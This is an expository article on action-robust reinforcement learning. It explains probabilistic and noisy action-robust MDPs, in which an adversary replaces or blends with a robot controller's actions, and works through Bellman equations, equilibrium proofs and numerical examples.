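# Action-robust Markov decision processes: reinforcement learning against adversaries that replace or perturb the agent's actions

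## Background: decisions, opponents and actions that go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most methods assume that the action the agent chooses is the one that takes effect. Action-robust reinforcement learning assumes that an adversary may alter the chosen action first, and trains the agent to do well despite the interference.

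A walking robot's controller commands a torque at each joint many times a second, but the joint may not move as commanded. A shove briefly moves the joint as though the controller had commanded something else. A worn motor delivers less torque than commanded at every step. A heavier load is less obviously an error of action, but *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) treats it as one, because extra weight acts much like an opponent pushing against the robot's motion. If a controller has trained only in a simulator with a perfect motor and the weight on the data sheet, its training included none of these disturbances.

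### Decisions over time

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition rule gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. For the robot, a state might be the joint angles and velocities, an action the list of torques, and the reward the forward speed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

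A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities and then draws. The value of a policy in state $s$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the Q-function at one step to the value at the next:

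$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

For the best possible policy, the value on the right becomes $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The Q-learning algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates of $Q$ and moves them a little towards the right-hand side after each observed transition.

This works because the right-hand side is a contraction. Write $T$ for the operation that takes a guess at the value function and returns the improved guess. For any two guesses $u$ and $v$,

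$$\lVert Tu-Tv\rVert_{\infty}\le\gamma\,\lVert u-v\rVert_{\infty},$$

where the double bars stand for the largest difference over all states. Each application of $T$ shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application leads to a single fixed point from any start. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten rounds remove about 65% of the error. Convergence proofs for action-robust methods lean on the same property: someone changes the Bellman equation to include an adversary and then has to show that the changed version still contracts.

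An ordinary MDP, in which the agent has no opponent, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it never randomizes its actions and uses the same rule at every time step.

### Opponents

A two-player zero-sum Markov game is an MDP with a second decision-maker. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953 as stochastic games. Both players see the state and act, the reward and next state depend on both actions, and whatever one player gains the other loses. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the value is $v^{\pi,\bar\pi}$, which the agent tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower. The robust value of the agent's policy is its value against the worst-case adversary, $\min_{\bar\pi}v^{\pi,\bar\pi}$.

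A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies $(\pi^*,\bar\pi^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$v^{\pi,\bar\pi^*}\le v^{\pi^*,\bar\pi^*}\le v^{\pi^*,\bar\pi}\quad\text{for all }\pi,\bar\pi.$$

Strong duality is the related property that the order of commitment makes no difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}v^{\pi,\bar\pi}=\min_{\bar\pi}\max_{\pi}v^{\pi,\bar\pi}.$$

The agent fixes its policy first on the left side, and the adversary goes first on the right. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the left side can't exceed the right. Strong duality holds when the two sides are equal.

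Whether there is a gap can depend on whether the players may randomise. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If only deterministic policies are allowed, an agent that commits first always loses 1 and an agent that replies always wins 1, which is the widest gap possible in this game. If both players may randomise, each chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and the value is 0 in either order. This matters in practice because some of the most popular algorithms for robot control learn only deterministic policies. The two action-robust formulations differ in whether restricting the players to such policies can create a gap.

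### Uncertain models

The older approach to robustness treats the model of the environment as uncertain. In a robust MDP the agent maximises its reward under the worst transition and reward model in a given uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. When only the transitions are uncertain, the objective is $\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}$ of the expected discounted reward. This is again a zero-sum game, in which an adversary chooses the model. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, trace the idea to Satia and Lave in 1973 and its modern form to papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. A typical set contains every transition distribution within some distance of an estimated one. The problem becomes tractable if the set is rectangular, which means that the worst case in one state places no restriction on the worst case in another. A deterministic policy suffices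 if the adversary can also choose separately for each action, but the agent may have to randomise if the adversary can choose only state by state. Tessler and colleagues object that there is no clear method for obtaining the uncertainty set, and that the theory, worked out mostly for small problems with a table entry per state, does not obviously extend to neural networks.

### Actors and critics

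Robots need the neural networks. Their states and torques vary continuously, and cutting the torques into steps soon gets out of hand: Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, calculate that an arm with seven joints and only three torque levels per joint already has $3^7=2187$ actions. Q-learning would have to find the best of them at every step. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training two networks. The critic estimates the Q-function and the actor outputs an action. For a deterministic actor $\mu_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, training follows the gradient

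$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\Big].$$

The first factor is the direction in which a small change in torque would raise the critic's estimate, and the second converts that direction into a change in the actor's parameters.

Three algorithms of this family recur in the action-robust literature. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient; Lillicrap and colleagues) trains a deterministic actor with the deterministic policy gradient. It reuses stored transitions and computes the critic's targets from slowly changing copies of the actor and critic networks. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, an extension of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. TD3 also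 updates the actor less often than the critics. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a randomised policy on fresh data from that policy and discourages updates that change the action probabilities too much at once.

TD3 also adds a little clipped random noise to the action when it computes the critic's target, which gives nearby actions similar values, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). So a standard method already contains a mild form of action perturbation, though in random directions, while an adversary would look for the worst direction.

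### From disturbance forces to disturbed actions

Control engineers had met the problem well before deep learning, and their answer was H-infinity control. Its starting point is that a wrong model and an outside disturbance look the same from the controller's side: in both cases the system ends up somewhere other than predicted. The designer therefore limits how strongly any disturbance $w$ can show up in the error $z$, the output that the controller should keep small. If the controller holds this amplification to at most some number $c$, the system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose own amplification is below $1/c$. The design problem is also a game,

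$$\min_{u}\max_{w}\int_0^\infty\big(z^{\top}z-c^{2}\,w^{\top}w\big)\,dt,$$

in which the controller picks the input $u$ and the opponent picks the disturbance, with a charge for its size.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Morimoto and Doya (conference paper 2000, journal version 2005), applied this game to learning. It added a "disturber" to the actor and the critic. The disturber learns the most harmful input it can find, and the reward includes a term that grows with the square of the disturbance, which discourages the disturber from relying on large inputs. In the test, a controller had to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright. Both the robust and the ordinary controller learned the task with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary one needed fewer swings. At 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. The test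 covered only one pendulum and one changed setting, but it showed the pattern that later work looks for, which is worse performance under training conditions in exchange for success outside them.

Chris Gaskett's pessimistic Q-learning of 2003 took another path. As García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present it, the algorithm changes only the target towards which Q-learning moves its estimates:

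$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *SQT*, describe Gaskett's rule as assuming that the best action will follow the current one with probability $1-\alpha$ and the worst with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary Q-learning. Gaskett wanted a compromise with Matthias Heger's earlier method, which plans for the worst outcome that chance could produce. In a test world with a cliff, Heger's method was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good. Gaskett's rule was about as pessimistic at $\alpha=0.5$, though the agent did sometimes reach the goal. García and Fernández group the two methods together, but the formulas they give show a difference that later proved important. Heger's method takes the minimum over the outcomes the environment could produce after an action, whereas Gaskett's takes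 it over the agent's own next actions.

Deep reinforcement learning research first studied adversaries that apply forces. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary network to push simulated robots at chosen points: the foot of Hopper, a one-legged jumper, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Both robots come from the MuJoCo tasks, a standard set of simulated control problems named after a physics engine. The agent and the adversary took turns learning, each training while the other was frozen. Over 50 training runs per task, the trained agents earned a higher average reward than a standard baseline on four tasks, even when no adversary was present.

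The weakness of this approach was that the adversary could overpower the agent. Pinto and colleagues already warned that very large forces make learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can converge faster than the agent, which then faces disturbances too aggressive to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues considered an adversary that shares the agent's action space. They called this "the naive way", comparing it to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, and preferred to give the adversary powers that the agent lacks. Two papers from 2019 returned to the shared action space. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, were concerned with systems such as power grids and traffic networks, where a component may fail or an attacker may take it over. In their model, a hostile controller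 chooses the next action with a known probability, which for Q-learning gives exactly Gaskett's target. The model also allows other kinds of controller, such as one that acts at random, and the agent can prepare for an attack without ever having experienced one. Tessler and colleagues (2019) defined two problems for continuous control. In the PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the NR-MDP, the executed action is always a blend of the two, with weight $\alpha$ on the adversary's.

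Moving the adversary to the agent's actions mainly made the setup simpler. A robust MDP needs a set of alternative models, and the method of Pinto and colleagues requires someone to choose where the forces act and how large they may be, plus a simulator that can apply them. In an action-robust MDP, a single number sets the adversary's strength, from $\alpha=0$ (the ordinary MDP) to $\alpha=1$ (full control). Nobody has to write down an uncertainty set, because $\alpha$ and the agent's own actions define one implicitly. Tessler and colleagues call this a major advantage but acknowledge that it is also a restriction, since the method cannot guard against every kind of worst case. For example, an adversary that acts only through a robot's motors cannot cause a disturbance that the motors themselves couldn't produce.

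## An adversary that sometimes takes over the action

At each step of the PR-MDP (probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process), the agent's action takes effect with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. Each step is drawn independently, so a takeover lasts one step, though several can occur in a row. The reward and the next state depend only on the action that took effect, regardless of who chose it. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agent loses control once in ten steps on average, and it can't tell in advance when.

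### The definition

Tessler and colleagues start from an ordinary MDP and two policies, $\pi$ for the agent and $\bar\pi$ for the adversary. Together these produce the mixture policy

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}_{\alpha}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

If the agent always pushes left and the adversary always pushes right, then at $\alpha=0.1$ the mixture pushes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The robust value of the agent's policy is then

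$$v^{\pi}_{\alpha}(s)=\min_{\bar\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{\text{mix}}_{\alpha}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

An optimal robust policy is one that maximises $v^{\pi}_{\alpha}$.

The definition lets the agent randomise but restricts the adversary to deterministic policies. This restriction does not weaken the adversary, because once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the sign of the reward reversed, in which some deterministic policy is optimal. The adversary can also choose not to interfere by copying the agent, so $\alpha$ is an upper limit on interference, and the robust value of a policy cannot rise as $\alpha$ grows.

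Tessler and colleagues assume finitely many states, a closed and bounded set of actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the action. These conditions guarantee that every state has a best action and a worst one.

### The Bellman equation

The PR-MDP becomes a zero-sum Markov game if the coin toss is averaged into the rules. When the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the expected reward is

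$$r_\alpha(s,a,b)=(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\,r(s,b).$$

The probabilities of reaching each next state are averaged with the same weights. Both averages have one term that depends only on $a$ and one that depends only on $b$, and almost all other properties of the PR-MDP follow from this.

Take any guess $v$ at the value of later states, and write $Q_v(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[v(s')]$ for the resulting value of action $a$. One step of the game is then worth $(1-\alpha)Q_v(s,a)+\alpha Q_v(s,b)$. The agent picks $a$ to make this large and the adversary picks $b$ to make it small, and since neither choice appears in the other's term, the two problems come apart:

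$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\min_b\big[(1-\alpha)Q_v(s,a)+\alpha Q_v(s,b)\big]=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_v(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q_v(s,b).$$

This operation is still a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, the corresponding $Q_v$ differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. So do their maxima and their minima, and so does a weighted average of the two. $T$ therefore has a single fixed point $v^*$, which satisfies

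$$v^*(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q^*(s,b),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v^*(s')].$$

Klima and colleagues, whose Q(κ) algorithm learns from the same equation, explain it in terms of who will control the next state. That state is worth the maximum Q-value if the agent will be in control, and the minimum if the adversary will. One could instead include who is in control in the state, but that would double the number of states. A single Q-function serves both players because $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ taking effect in state $s$, whoever chose it. The adversary in this equation looks ahead as far as the agent does, so it will pass up immediate damage if another action does more harm in the long run.

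### Why neither player has to randomise

Suppose first that the game lasts a single step. If the agent randomises, its term is an average of the values $Q(s,a)$, which can't exceed the largest of them, so it can do at least as well by always choosing the best action. Likewise, the adversary can always choose the action with the smallest value. Only one of the two actions takes effect in a PR-MDP, so neither player's best choice depends on the other's, and it makes no difference who commits first. Even an adversary that saw the agent's intended action before choosing its own would gain nothing. In matching pennies, by contrast, each player would benefit from seeing the other's coin.

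The argument extends to the whole game. Let $\pi^*$ pick an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state, and let $\bar\pi^*$ pick one with the lowest.

1. Hold the adversary at $\bar\pi^*$. The agent now faces an ordinary MDP, and $v^*$ satisfies the optimality equation of that MDP. No policy of the agent, randomised or not, can earn more than $v^*$.
2. Hold the agent at $\pi^*$. By the same reasoning, no policy of the adversary can push the agent below $v^*$.

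The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and both are deterministic and stationary. Strong duality follows, even if both players must use deterministic policies. Tessler and colleagues state this as a proposition and prove it slightly differently. They use a general minimax theorem for randomised policies to show that a value exists, then use the separation into two terms to show that a deterministic policy attains it.

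Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give another proof, for episodes of a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. They work backwards from the last step, where $Q$ is just the reward and the two terms separate at once. At each earlier step they show that one pair of policies is optimal from every possible next state, so neither player has to sacrifice one future state for another. The separation then carries back one more step. Their argument also yields an equation for the robust value of any fixed policy, optimal or not. In the discounted notation used here it reads

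$$v^{\pi}_{\alpha}(s)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\alpha}(s,a)\big]+\alpha\min_b Q^{\pi}_{\alpha}(s,b).$$

Learning only deterministic policies, as DDPG does, therefore does not prevent an algorithm from finding an optimal policy in a PR-MDP, though the algorithm may still fail to find one for other reasons.

### Where the threat enters

In state $s$, the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$, as in ordinary Q-learning. For a given Q-function, the adversary doesn't change this choice, because the factor $1-\alpha$ scales the values of all the agent's actions equally and the adversary's term doesn't depend on which action the agent chooses.

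In a PR-MDP, an agent at the top of a cliff can do nothing at that step to make a push less likely or less harmful. The danger lowers $v^*(s)$, the value of the cliff-top state $s$, and so lowers the value of every action that leads to $s$. The agent therefore has to be careful one step earlier, when it can still go somewhere else.

It follows that the adversary has no effect on the optimal policy in problems without consequences. If $\gamma=0$, or if the next state doesn't depend on the action, the robust policy and the ordinary one coincide for every $\alpha$ below 1. (At $\alpha=1$ the agent never acts, and all policies are equally good.)

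### A cliff edge and a path

For example, let $\gamma=0.9$. From a start state, the agent moves to either a cliff edge or a safe path and receives no reward for the move. At the edge, "forward" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent at the edge, while "step off" gives 0 and ends the episode. On the path, "walk" gives 0.8 and "stop" gives 0, and the agent stays on the path after either action.

Without an adversary, the agent chooses the edge, because going forward there forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while walking on the path forever is worth $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$.

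With an adversary, the worst action at the edge is to step off and the worst on the path is to stop. The Bellman equation gives

$$v_{\text{edge}}=(1-\alpha)(1+0.9\,v_{\text{edge}})+\alpha\cdot 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{edge}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{0.1+0.9\alpha},$$
$$v_{\text{path}}=(1-\alpha)(0.8+0.9\,v_{\text{path}})+\alpha\,(0.9\,v_{\text{path}})\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{path}}=8(1-\alpha).$$

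At $\alpha=0.1$ the edge is worth 4.74 and the path 7.2, so the agent now prefers the path. A takeover on the path loses one step's reward, but a takeover at the edge also loses all later reward. This lowers the effective discount factor at the edge from 0.9 to 0.81. The two values are equal when $0.1+0.9\alpha=1/8$, or $\alpha=1/36\approx0.028$, so the agent is indifferent when the adversary acts on average once in 36 steps.

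At the edge, though, the agent still chooses "forward", which is worth $1+0.9\times4.74=5.26$, over "step off", which is worth 0. It may well end up at the edge, because the adversary can also take over in the start state and send it there.

The table shows what each plan is worth from the start state, counting that possibility.

| Choice at the start | Nobody interferes | Worst adversary, $\alpha=0.1$ |
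|---|---:|---:|
| Cliff edge | 9.00 | 4.26 |
| Safe path | 7.20 | 6.26 |

The robust plan's nominal performance (the reward when nothing interferes) is a fifth lower than the non-robust plan's, but its reward under attack is almost 50% higher. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on whether takeovers happen and whether they are as well targeted as the model assumes. An agent that slipped at random would step off the edge half as often as one facing the modeled adversary.

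### How far the adversary can move the agent's behaviour

The same adversary has a description that doesn't mention coins. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions over actions is

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|,$$

which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn $p$ into $q$. Consider all the policies that, in every state, lie within distance $\alpha$ of the agent's policy. This set is a ball of radius $\alpha$ around $\pi$, and it is natural to ask whether it is the same as the set of mixtures the adversary can produce.

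The executed policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies $\tilde\pi-\pi=\alpha(\bar\pi-\pi)$, so its distance from $\pi$ is $\alpha$ times the distance between $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$, which is at most 1. Every mixture is therefore inside the ball, as Liu and colleagues note.

For a deterministic policy the converse holds too. Say the agent always chooses $a_0$ in some state. The distance from its policy to $\tilde\pi$ is then $1-\tilde\pi(a_0)$, so any $\tilde\pi$ in the ball gives $a_0$ a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha>0$, define

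$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\tilde\pi(a)-(1-\alpha)\pi(a)}{\alpha}.$$

The entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this is a valid policy for the adversary, and mixing it with the agent's policy gives $\tilde\pi$. The set of executed policies therefore equals the ball.

For a randomised policy, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the set of mixtures is smaller than the ball. A mixture must leave each action at least $1-\alpha$ of its original probability, while the ball limits only the total probability moved. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and $\alpha=0.1$. The first action's probability can range from 0.45 to 0.55 in a mixture and from 0.40 to 0.60 in the ball. If the first action is worth 10 and the second 0, the worst mixture is worth 4.5 and the worst policy in the ball is worth 4.

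This difference does not change the solution. Passing from mixtures to the ball can lower the value of a randomised policy but never raise it, and it does not affect the value of a deterministic policy. Since the best policy against mixtures is deterministic, it is also the best policy against the whole ball, with the same value. The guarantee of the PR-MDP therefore covers any fault under which the agent's chosen action goes through with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in each state, whatever happens the rest of the time.

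This model doesn't cover a fault that changes every action slightly. A motor that always delivers 99% of the commanded torque never executes the commanded action, so the distance between the commanded and executed policies is 1, the largest possible.

### Letting the takeover probability vary

A single $\alpha$ makes the adversary equally likely to take over in every state. Tessler and colleagues mention in passing that $\alpha$ could instead depend on the state, as $\alpha(s)$. The general model of Klima and colleagues includes this dependence. It has a list of possible controllers, and each one's probability of choosing the action may vary with the state. Their algorithms, however, use a constant probability.

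The theory survives the change without new work. Within one state, $\alpha(s)$ is just a number, so the equation becomes

$$v^*(s)=\big(1-\alpha(s)\big)\max_a Q^*(s,a)+\alpha(s)\min_b Q^*(s,b),$$

and the separation, the contraction and the deterministic optimum all carry over. The solution can be quite different, however. Put a handrail at the cliff edge that cuts the takeover probability there to 0.02, and leave it at 0.1 on the path. The edge is now worth $0.98/0.118\approx8.31$ against 7.2 for the path, and the agent goes back to the edge. A designer who used 0.1 everywhere would have made it avoid the edge for no good reason. The price of the extra detail is that somebody has to know $\alpha(s)$, and much of the appeal of the PR-MDP was that it needed only one number.

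The probability could also depend on the agent's action, for instance because large torques are more likely to trip a safety cut-out. The agent would then maximise $(1-\alpha(s,a))\,Q^*(s,a)+\alpha(s,a)\min_b Q^*(s,b)$. A deterministic policy is still enough, since the adversary's worst action is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent no longer always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$. If the worst action is worth 0, an action worth 10 that is replaced half the time is worse than an action worth 8 that is replaced one time in ten.

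*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adjusts the intensity of the perturbations during training. This changes the agent's training problem over time, whereas $\alpha(s)$ describes a single problem in which some states are more dangerous than others.

### Replacing an action or deleting it

The adversary in a PR-MDP overrules the agent's choice after the agent has made it. Another kind of adversary removes actions before the agent chooses, as when a broken actuator makes some movements unavailable. If this adversary can remove one action per state and the agent then takes the best remaining one, the value of a state becomes the second-highest $Q(s,a)$, which may be barely below the highest when many actions are similar. If there are only two actions, the agent has no choice left and the second-highest value is also the lowest,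 so the value equation is the same as in a PR-MDP with $\alpha=1$.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) makes the one direct comparison between removing a player's actions and replacing them. It uses Kuhn poker, a miniature game with three cards and two actions, in which the attacked player can face six distinct situations. One learned adversary removed actions, and another, with the same training budget, replaced the player's chosen action with a different legal one. Over ten random seeds, the attacked player averaged −0.02 per hand with no attack, −0.24 under replacement and −1.01 under removal. Kujur concludes that removal is about four times as damaging, and attributes the difference to replacement preserving the player's ability to choose.

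The explanation is reasonable, but most of the fourfold gap seems to come from how much control the adversary had, so it is weak evidence about the two kinds of attack in general. In Kuhn poker, removing an action dictates the move, so the removal adversary had complete control wherever it acted. Kujur doesn't report how often the other adversary replaced an action, so its $\alpha$ is unknown. In a second experiment in the same paper, when the removal adversary could act in only one to four of the six situations, the player's average was between −0.21 and −0.28, about the same as under replacement. The average fell to −0.72 at five situations and −0.98 at six, where choosing at random which action to remove did nearly as much damage (−0.92).

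Poker also falls outside the theory above. The player can't see the opponent's card, and the opponent keeps learning and can exploit predictable moves. A deterministic policy may therefore do poorly even with no interference.

Kujur's better evidence that deleting actions is a distinct problem comes from a pursuit game on a five-by-five grid, where the fleeing player has five actions. Always deleting "up" made no difference (the average was 0.71, against 0.70 without an attack), because the player found another route. An adversary that chose which action to delete separately for each position brought the average down to −0.58, even though the player usually still had several actions to choose from.

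## An adversary that adds bounded noise to every action

The NR-MDP (noisy action-robust Markov decision process) suits faults that the PR-MDP leaves out, such as the motor that always delivers 99% of the commanded torque. The NR-MDP's adversary interferes at every step but has only limited influence on each action.

### The mixing rule

If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the robot executes

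$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b,$$

and the reward and next state follow from this blend as they would from any other action. As in the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues let the agent randomise and look for the policy with the highest robust value. The weak motor is one possible adversary: with $\alpha=0.1$, choosing $b=0.9a$ turns every command into $0.9a+0.09a=0.99a$.

The robot must be able to perform the blended action, so the action space must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Torques between −1 and 1 meet this condition, but discrete choices, such as moving left or right or opening or shutting a gripper, don't. The PR-MDP also works for discrete choices because it always executes one player's action unaltered.

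The same $\alpha$ means different things in the two models. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary in the PR-MDP replaces the agent's action with probability 0.1, while in the NR-MDP the executed action is always a weighted average, with weight 0.1 on the adversary's action. Suppose the agent commands 0.5 and the adversary −1. The NR-MDP executes 0.35 at every step, whereas the PR-MDP executes either 0.5 or −1, with an average of 0.35.

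### Mixing compared with adding

When actions lie in $[-1,1]$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a command of 0.5 contributes 0.45 to the blend and the adversary contributes between −0.1 and 0.1, so the executed action lies between 0.35 and 0.55. The adversary can lower this command by 0.15 but raise it by only 0.05, because the mixing rule shrinks the agent's command by a tenth before adding the adversary's noise.

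An additive action adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the command $a$ without scaling $a$ down, so the robot executes $a+\delta$. Each component of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a command of 0.5 can become any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) build their training method on this adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*.

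When an action is near a limit, adding noise can push it outside the permitted range. A command of 0.95 could become 1.05, which the motor can't deliver, so the motor or the simulator has to clip it to 1. Clipping favours the agent because it removes the part of the noise that would push the command past the limit. Nie and colleagues scale all actions to $[-1,1]$ but define the executed action as $a+\delta$, without a clipping step.

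| Command | Mixing, $\alpha=0.1$ | Adding and clipping, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.755 to 0.955 | 0.85 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

An agent facing additive noise could multiply its own commands by 0.9 and get the same intervals as in the mixing column. So on this range the NR-MDP is the additive game with $\varepsilon=\alpha$ and one extra rule, that the agent may not command more than $1-\alpha$ in either direction. Without that rule the agent has more options, so its best robust value is at least as high. The difference matters most in tasks that need nearly full torque, such as a jump, because an agent in an NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ can command at most 90% of full torque before the adversary's perturbation is added.

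### A game in which it pays to be unpredictable

Tessler and colleagues show with a one-state example that the best policy in an NR-MDP may have to randomise. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action, so the reward increases with distance from zero in either direction.

When $\alpha=0.1$ and the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, so the executed action is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and the reward is 0.64. Always choosing −1 gives the same reward, and any action nearer zero gives less. The best deterministic policy therefore guarantees 0.64.

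Now let the agent choose −1 or 1 with equal probability. Against any $b$, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(0.9+0.1b)^2+\tfrac12(-0.9+0.1b)^2=0.81+0.01\,b^2.$$

The cross terms cancel because a push that hurts one of the agent's choices helps the other. The adversary's best choice is therefore $b=0$, and the agent is guaranteed 0.81. For general $\alpha$ the expression is $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2$. The paper misprints the last term as $\alpha^2b$, which would put the minimum at $b=-1$ and give 0.80. Its result of $(1-\alpha)^2$ is correct.

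If the adversary commits first, its best choice is again $b=0$, because the agent would earn more by matching the sign of any nonzero $b$. The agent replies with 1 or −1 and earns 0.81. With deterministic policies, the game's value is therefore 0.64 when the agent commits first and 0.81 when the adversary does, so strong duality fails. If the agent may randomise, the value is 0.81 in either order.

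The gap grows from 0.17 to a third of the maximum reward at $\alpha=1/3$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary can completely cancel any fixed action, but a randomising agent still earns 0.25.

### Why the order of moves matters

The PR-MDP avoids this gap because its payoff splits into a separate term for each player. With the same reward and $\alpha=0.1$, the agent chooses 1, the adversary chooses 0, and the game is worth $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$ whoever moves first. In an NR-MDP, the reward squares a combination of both choices, so the adversary's best direction depends on which side the agent has chosen. The adversary therefore gains by moving second unless the agent randomises, as in matching pennies.

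How much a deterministic agent loses depends on the shape of the Q-function. If more torque is always better, the agent commands 1 and the adversary −1 regardless of what the other does, and there is no gap. If the Q-function is concave in the action (a single hill that curves downwards everywhere), a deterministic agent also loses nothing, because it can replace a random draw with the average of the distribution, which does at least as well under any push.

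When the reward function is shaped like a hill, the adversary, rather than the agent, benefits from randomising. Let the reward be $-(x-0.3)^2$, where $x$ is the executed action. If the agent commits first, it aims its own contribution at 0.3, the adversary shifts it by 0.1, and the reward is −0.01. If the adversary commits first to a single push, the agent can cancel it, and the reward is 0. Strong duality for deterministic policies fails here as well, but this does not hurt an agent that learns a deterministic policy.

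Robot-control algorithms that learn only deterministic policies can't find the best solution when good actions lie on both sides of bad ones, however long they train. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right but must not drive straight on. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) stress this objection to applying deterministic policy gradients to the NR-MDP in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, and look for a probability distribution over policies instead.

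### What the adversary can see

The benefit of randomising depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the calculation above, the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not the action drawn at this step. If it sees the draw before it moves, it pushes 1 down to 0.8 and −1 up to −0.8, and the agent earns 0.64 either way. In symbols, writing $Q$ for the value of the executed action, the agent's best guarantee changes from

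$$\max_{\pi}\min_b\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)\big]\quad\text{to}\quad\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_b Q((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)\Big].$$

The right-hand expression is an average of the guarantees of single actions, so it can't exceed the best of them. A deterministic policy is therefore always good enough against an adversary that sees the sampled action. If the agent's policy is deterministic, seeing the action doesn't help the adversary, which can already work out the action from the policy.

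The additive game follows the same pattern, with a complication from clipping.

| Squared reward, strength 0.1 | Mixing | Adding and clipping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent commits to one action | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Agent randomises, adversary can't see the draw | 0.81 | 0.905 |
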